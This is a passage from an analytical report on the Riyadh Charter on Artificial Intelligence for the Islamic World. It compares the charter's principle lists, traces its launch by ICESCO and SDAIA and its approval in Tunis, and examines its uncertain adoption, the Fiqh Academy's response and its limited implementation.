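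Universities banned invented sources and plagiarism long before chatbots, but it is more unusual to make this demand a cornerstone of an AI ethics charter. The choice fits ICESCO's focus on knowledge. But ICESCO presents the principle outside the four groups, so it is unclear whether the duty falls on the chatbot's maker, the student, the university or all of them.

### Two lists of principles

In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the charter into practice through joint initiatives based on its principles. ICESCO named seven of these principles, and Zawya's *SDAIA, ICESCO to activate Riyadh Charter on AI across 53 member states* lists the same seven. Apart from small differences in wording and order, they are the same as the seven in SDAIA's national AI Ethics Principles. The table pairs each with the closest principle in ICESCO's 2024 summary.

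| December 2025 agreement | Closest match in ICESCO's 2024 summary |
|---|---|
| Integrity and fairness | Fairness |
| Privacy and security | None |
| Reliability and safety | Precautionary prudence; reliability, but as a virtue of people |
| Transparency and explainability | Truth and authenticity, which is meant to go further |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability of institutions; responsibility of people |
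| Humanity | Human dignity; human control |
| Social and environmental benefits | Well-being and solidarity, with nothing on the environment |

Relevance, resilience, wisdom, competence and compensation have no clear counterpart among the seven principles. The two lists also differ in how they use shared terms. Reliability in the 2024 summary is a quality of developers and users, while "reliability and safety" in an AI ethics text normally refers to systems. The later list combines accountability and responsibility in one principle, while the 2024 summary assigns one to institutions and the other to people.

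Both lists may be incomplete. AlMalik mentioned respect for privacy when he described the charter at the launch, so ICESCO's summary probably left out at least that. ICESCO introduced the agreement's seven principles with the word "include", so there may be others.

### Where did the seven principles come from?

SDAIA probably did not replace ICESCO's principles with its own while helping to finish the charter, though it may have added some or edited the wording. If it had replaced them, ICESCO would hardly have given ministers such a different list three weeks later. The October paper reuses a lot of older material and still calls the charter a draft in places, so its summary could describe a version from before SDAIA's changes. AlMalik's remarks at the launch make that less likely, because he was describing the finished charter and named dignity, equity, solidarity, and truth and originality,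 mostly the same terms as in the October summary.

ICESCO could also have borrowed from the Saudi principles, which would explain some overlap even if SDAIA drafted nothing. It had studied them before the launch, and its concept note refers to a table comparing them with those of Malaysia, Jordan, the UAE and Egypt. But fairness and accountability appear in nearly every text on AI ethics, so their presence in the charter does not suggest a Saudi source in particular. ICESCO's praise was also for how the Saudi text applies principles, and four countries shared that praise.

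The less common items on the 2024 list seem closer to the Montreal Declaration, whose ten principles include well-being, solidarity, equity, prudence and responsibility. All five have a counterpart in ICESCO's summary, and Dilhac worked on both projects. This is not proof either, because other texts on ICESCO's reading list share some of these words, but his influence would explain the 2024 list better than SDAIA's would.

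The most likely explanation is that the 2025 agreement restated the charter in SDAIA's terms. This would explain why the close match with the Saudi principles appears in a document that SDAIA signed and not in the earlier summary. SDAIA also had a practical reason to prefer its own headings, since its national guidance already used them. Officials writing the agreement may simply have used the list they knew, without intending to change the charter's meaning.

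If the seven principles appear in the charter in those words, this explanation is wrong and the October summary was the loose paraphrase. Checking the full text, which runs to nine pages in the journal, would settle that, but not who wrote the principles. That would require dated drafts from before and after SDAIA joined the work, and neither organisation seems to have published any.

The choice of list has practical consequences for governments. A ministry that bases a training course on the seven principles would cover privacy and security, which the 2024 summary leaves out. But the course might never mention compensation for people AI has harmed, or the principle of truth and authenticity, which ICESCO considers its own contribution to the field.

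## How was the charter launched, and who has adopted it since?

AlMalik announced the Riyadh Charter on 11 September 2024, the second day of SDAIA's three-day GAIN Summit in Riyadh. ICESCO's Executive Council approved it in Tunis five and a half months later. The 2022 mandate also called for adoption by the General Conference. The Conference met in Kazan in May 2026, but ICESCO does not seem to have announced that it adopted the charter there.

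### The launch

SDAIA and ICESCO describe the launch slightly differently. SDAIA (2024) placed it in a session called "Strategic Governance of AI between Legislation and Ethics" and listed AlMalik, Alghamdi and three other senior Saudi officials as participants. ICESCO (2024) described a session with almost the same title that it had organised on 10 September, the day before the official launch. Hammami moderated that session, and Shili presented the charter's main principles. The speakers included Richard Sterling of the consultancy Oxford Insights, Said Jaboob of the Omani university that hosts ICESCO's chair, and Goffi, the philosopher from the Muscat workshop. There were probably two events, and SDAIA used the title of the first for the second.

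Both sponsors credited a third partner, the Saudi National Commission for Education, Culture and Science, which connects the Saudi government with ICESCO and UNESCO. SDAIA wrote that the launch took place "in cooperation with" the commission. ICESCO reported that AlMalik thanked the commission and the universities in Oman and Morocco for contributing to the charter through workshops. Each university had hosted or co-organised a workshop, but ICESCO's later account of the consultation lists no role for the commission in any of them. The commission may have helped mainly with the launch.

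ICESCO presented the charter as the result of its commitment to the values of the Islamic world. SDAIA described the launch as part of its efforts to form partnerships with international institutions, and linked it to the kingdom's digital transformation. SDAIA's round-up of the day, PR Newswire's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity Continues* (2024), lists the charter alongside training deals signed by Huawei and Pearson and SDAIA's new guidelines on deepfakes. SDAIA opened the guidelines for public consultation that day, but not the charter.

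### Three promises

AlMalik made three promises at the launch. A monitoring committee, advised by experts, would follow progress in AI and make recommendations to policymakers. ICESCO would lead a consortium of governmental and non-governmental organisations to help member states build infrastructure for the digital economy. ICESCO and SDAIA would together train 25,000 young people in AI. SDAIA's press release mentions none of these promises.

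ICESCO does not appear to have announced members or a first meeting for either the committee or the consortium. Its reports on the 2025 and 2026 Council sessions, and on its later agreement with SDAIA, do not mention either body. Both could exist without publicity, though a committee advising policymakers in 53 countries would be hard to keep secret. AlMalik described a committee that would monitor AI in general, and did not say that it would investigate breaches of the charter.

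In May 2026 ICESCO launched "Artificial Intelligence for All", an initiative to strengthen people's AI skills, which it announced at a symposium of its science sector (ICESCO, 2026). By October it also had a programme called "10,000 AI Leaders", and it reports that AlMalik set aside 200 of the places for teachers and school leaders from International Baccalaureate schools. Neither closely matches the promise to train 25,000 young people. "10,000 AI Leaders" has a smaller target and gives some places to working teachers, and ICESCO does not mention SDAIA in connection with it. Even the original 25,000 would have come to fewer than 500 people per member state.

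ICESCO's finances may be part of the problem. On 10 September 2026, about two years after the launch, its General Conference held an extraordinary session about them. It endorsed temporary measures under an emergency plan, the most important being to get member states to pay their contributions and arrears (ICESCO, 2026). An organisation in that position would struggle to fund a consortium for digital infrastructure, and would probably need SDAIA or another donor to pay for training on the scale AlMalik promised.

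### Approval in Tunis

Three weeks after the launch, ICESCO presented the charter to education ministers in Muscat. The ministers could help get its principles into schools, but under the mandate, their conference had no part in adopting it.

The Executive Council considered the charter at its 45th session, in Tunis on 26 February 2025. On 2 March, Arab News, relaying the Saudi Press Agency, reported that all 53 member states had attended and approved the charter unanimously, and that SDAIA had taken part. Hammami presented the text. ICESCO (2025) covered the decision much more briefly, mentioning the "endorsement" of the charter at the end of a sentence about amendments to its staff regulations and a compensation fund, with no vote count or attendance figure.

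The report of unanimity is plausible, because governments have little reason to oppose a non-binding ethics text, and the Council may have approved it without objection. It is less certain that all 53 member states attended, since only 44 took part in the Council's next session, in May 2026, although they could join remotely, according to ICESCO (2026). Whether all 53 attended has no legal effect, because the Council needs two thirds of those attending. But "53 states approved the charter" may mean only that the Council, on which all 53 have a seat, approved it.

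The Council also had little time for the text. According to ICESCO's *Under the Patronage of H.E. President Kaïs Saïed* (2025) and the closing report, the session opened and closed on the same day. That day, the Council approved a new media sector, at least three new centres, including one for poetry, and two observers. It also heard reports on the past year's work and discussed conditions in Palestine.

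### Launching before approval

ICESCO and SDAIA announced the charter to an audience from 100 countries before either of ICESCO's governing bodies had voted on the finished text.

This must have made changes harder. If a delegate in Tunis had wanted a stronger principle on privacy, the Council could have sent the charter back, but ICESCO would then have had to reopen a text it had launched with SDAIA under the name of the Saudi capital. An objection would also have looked like criticism of the host. A delegate with a modest concern would probably not have raised it, especially as the charter imposed no duties.

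Member states had earlier chances to influence the charter, at the Council's sessions in 2022 and 2024 and in the workshops. The vote in Tunis is good evidence that governments could accept the charter, but weak evidence that they helped write it. ICESCO has not reported any amendments between the launch and the vote.

### Has the General Conference adopted it?

The next regular General Conference took place in Kazan, in the Russian republic of Tatarstan, in May 2026. The Council in Tunis had agreed that Saudi Arabia would host it, and ICESCO's reports do not explain the move. ICESCO (2026) listed the session's business as three applications for observer status, reports on past activities, and the strategic plan and budget for 2026–2029. The charter is not on this list or named in ICESCO's closing report.

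The closing report leaves open whether the Conference adopted the charter. ICESCO (2026) wrote that the Conference "approved all documents and recommendations", which could include the charter. The Conference also approved the Executive Council's report on its work since the previous regular session, a period that includes the Tunis vote. ICESCO might treat that approval as adoption, but approving a report that records a decision is weaker than adopting the text itself.

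The charter's adoption in Kazan remains unconfirmed. ICESCO publicises the charter, its main AI text, so often that it would be odd not to mention adopting it there. The session's final report and resolutions, listed in ICESCO's *The 15th Session of the General Conference*, should record a decision if there was one.

The duty to put the charter before national authorities begins only once the Conference has adopted it as a recommendation. If the Conference has done so, each state that approved the charter has a year to submit it, until around May 2027.

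The charter is not law in either case. It is not a treaty that states ratify, and a company or ministry would have to follow it only if a national law or contract required it.

### The Fiqh Academy

AlMalik presented the charter to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy during its session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. ICESCO (2025) reports "significant acclaim" from senior scholars there. Some called for the academy to include the charter in its final recommendations and circulate it to all 57 OIC member states.

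AlMalik, who asked the academy to recognise the charter, also chaired the committee that drafted the academy's decisions, including its response to his request. He had been a member of the academy since 2020 and served as rapporteur of the session on AI. Other members could still refuse, and the council had to agree to the final text.

The academy went less far than those scholars had asked. In the preamble of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the council notes that it had reviewed the Riyadh Charter "issued by ICESCO in 2025". The year is wrong for the launch, though it fits the approval in Tunis, and the council does not mention SDAIA. The rulings that follow make no reference to the charter. They hold that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

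- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful;
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm;
- it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols;
- it must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms;
- it must not threaten individual, social or national security;
- its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The last condition resembles the charter's principle of truth and authenticity, but scholars could easily have reached it without the charter. The council made two recommendations, to study whether AI can have legal personality and to hold more symposiums, and neither involves adopting or circulating the charter. The abstract in the journal reprint of *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* says that Islamic scholars have "widely recognized and endorsed" the charter. Individual scholars may have done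 so, but the resolution is evidence only that the academy's council considered it.

### Putting it into practice

On 15 December 2025, AlMalik and Alghamdi signed an agreement in Riyadh to "adopt and implement" the charter, as ICESCO put it. The agreement aims for joint initiatives, more AI knowledge and skills in member states, and safe use of the technology. Zawya also lists building specialised national capacities, but gives no figures or deadlines. Neither announcement repeats the earlier target of 25,000 trainees. Hammami called the charter a "unified governance framework" for Islamic countries, but the agreement has only two parties, ICESCO and SDAIA, and it created no obligations for governments other than Saudi Arabia's.

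The charter's most concrete product so far is the Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Index, which ICESCO launched in Baku. Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* describes it as one of the main initiatives to come out of the charter. At the launch, SDAIA spokesman Majid Al-Shehri said the index would turn the charter's principles into indicators, standards and plans for assessing each country's AI readiness and progress.

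Readiness, however, is different from ethics. A country with large data centres and thousands of engineers, but no way for people to challenge an automated decision, would do well on readiness and badly on the charter's principle of redress. Al-Shehri also described Saudi Arabia's own national index, which rates government bodies on governance, infrastructure, skills, data quality, applications and impact. If the Islamic World index follows a similar plan, ethics would be at most part of one heading. In May 2026 ICESCO's staff briefed the Executive Council on a "Baku Declaration" about a study of the index, so work on it was continuing.

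No member state seems to have announced a law, procurement rule or curriculum based on the charter. In January 2026, AlMalik was still asking education ministries to include the charter's principles in their plans for teaching AI, according to ICESCO (2026).

UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026 was an obvious opportunity to promote the charter. Hassan reported that Alghamdi told delegates to turn "shared principles into action" and co-chaired a closed meeting of ministers. The joint statement that followed came from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the Riyadh centre for AI ethics that Habib had directed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). ICESCO did not co-author it. There is no sign that delegates used the charter, though ministers may have discussed it in private.

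### Outside reception

Almost everything published about the charter comes from ICESCO, SDAIA or news outlets that repeat their statements. No independent critique has come to light, though some may exist, particularly in Arabic. The closest thing to one is research on the wider group of AI governance documents to which the charter belongs. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), a study of AI adoption in the six Gulf monarchies, found a sharp rise in such documents in 2024 and concluded that their effect on real uses of AI "remains difficult to ascertain". The charter's own effect seems hard to determine too.

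The Saudi government plainly wants to be seen as a leader in AI ethics. Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, the culture minister and chairman of the National Commission, said that hosting UNESCO's forum reflected the kingdom's "advanced position" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, 2026). AlMalik is Saudi Arabia's nominee as head of ICESCO, so Saudis signed the December 2025 agreement on both sides. SDAIA, whose first board included the heads of the kingdom's intelligence and security services, is an awkward sponsor for the charter's principles on privacy and human dignity.

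The sponsors have not answered this criticism directly, perhaps because nobody has raised it with them publicly. AlMalik generally defends the charter with ICESCO's original argument that international texts overlook Islamic values, while SDAIA says the charter encourages uses of AI consistent with "globally shared human values". They could add that 51 member states supported AlMalik's nomination for a second term, and that a government's desire for prestige does not make a useful text less useful.

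Arab governments can also choose from other regional texts. The Arab League has adopted an Arab AI Ethics Charter, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits with making governance in the region more coherent. The League's education and culture body, ALECSO, has published a third charter, with guidance on AI in education, culture and scientific research. ICESCO chose nearly the same fields to set its own charter apart.
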